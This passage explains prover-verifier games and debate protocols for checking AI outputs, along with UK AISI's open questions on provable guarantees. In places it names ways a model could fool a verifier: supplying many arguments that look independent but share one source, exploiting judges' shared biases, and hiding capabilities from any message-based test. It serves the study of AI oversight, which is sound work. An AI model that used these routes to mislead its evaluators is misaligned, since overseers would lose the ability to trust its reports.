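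Complexity classes describe how the work needed to solve problems grows with their size, so a single instance can be trivial. For example, "For every yes-or-no value of $x$ there is a different value of $y$" is obviously true, even though it belongs to a family of problems as hard as any in PSPACE. Any finite set of problems could also be answered from a stored list. The current cases therefore aren't necessarily hard, though Shu and colleagues are right that PSPACE leaves designers room for harder tests.

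A protocol that can prove a larger class of problems in theory can also work less well in practice. In Hammond and Adam-Day's graph experiment, two provers questioned separately could in theory prove far more than one, but the verifier learned more from a conversation with one prover.

The prover's limited computing power can help the evaluator. Soundness usually has to hold against provers with unlimited computing power, but a real model can't break good encryption. A designer can therefore use encryption to build interactive arguments, protocols whose soundness holds only against provers with realistic computing power. The evaluator then relies on the encryption as well as the code.

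### Open questions about provable guarantees

UK AISI lists several unsolved questions about prover-verifier games in its research agenda. It asks for which problems researchers can prove guarantees, how closely those problems match the tasks people will give deployed systems, and whether such games provably can't guarantee safety for some real tasks.

Guarantees exist for formal claims when the protocol is known and the verifier is a correct program. Parts of mathematics, circuit design and software repair meet these conditions, but diagnosis, research advice and most questions in the humanities don't. By the imitation argument, no protocol based only on a model's messages can certify that the model lacks an ability. A developer would need such a certificate to show that a model is too weak to be dangerous.

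UK AISI also asks how to tell whether separate pieces of evidence are independent. It warns that a model could supply many arguments that look independent but have a common source, and that human judges share biases that persist over time. Replacing model verifiers with people therefore wouldn't necessarily make repetition work, because a hundred people who are all convinced by the same false argument provide little more protection than one.

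Several of its questions concern the debate with an estimator. The proof that a good estimator exists uses an exponential-time algorithm, and UK AISI suspects that this is unavoidable without further assumptions. The estimator also needs more computing power than the prover, which is a problem if the prover is the most capable model available. The stability condition excludes arguments that depend on every step, but most real arguments have at least one step that could invalidate the whole argument if it were wrong, such as the initial interpretation of the question. The current theorems assume that all the players know which steps these are.

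When debaters cannot establish an answer to a question, the existing theorems allow the debate to end with any answer. UK AISI suggests defining honesty separately from correctness, so that a protocol could at least guarantee the model's best guess. This weaker guarantee would be useful to evaluators on questions that nobody can settle, but no one has yet found a definition of honesty that allows it to be proved.
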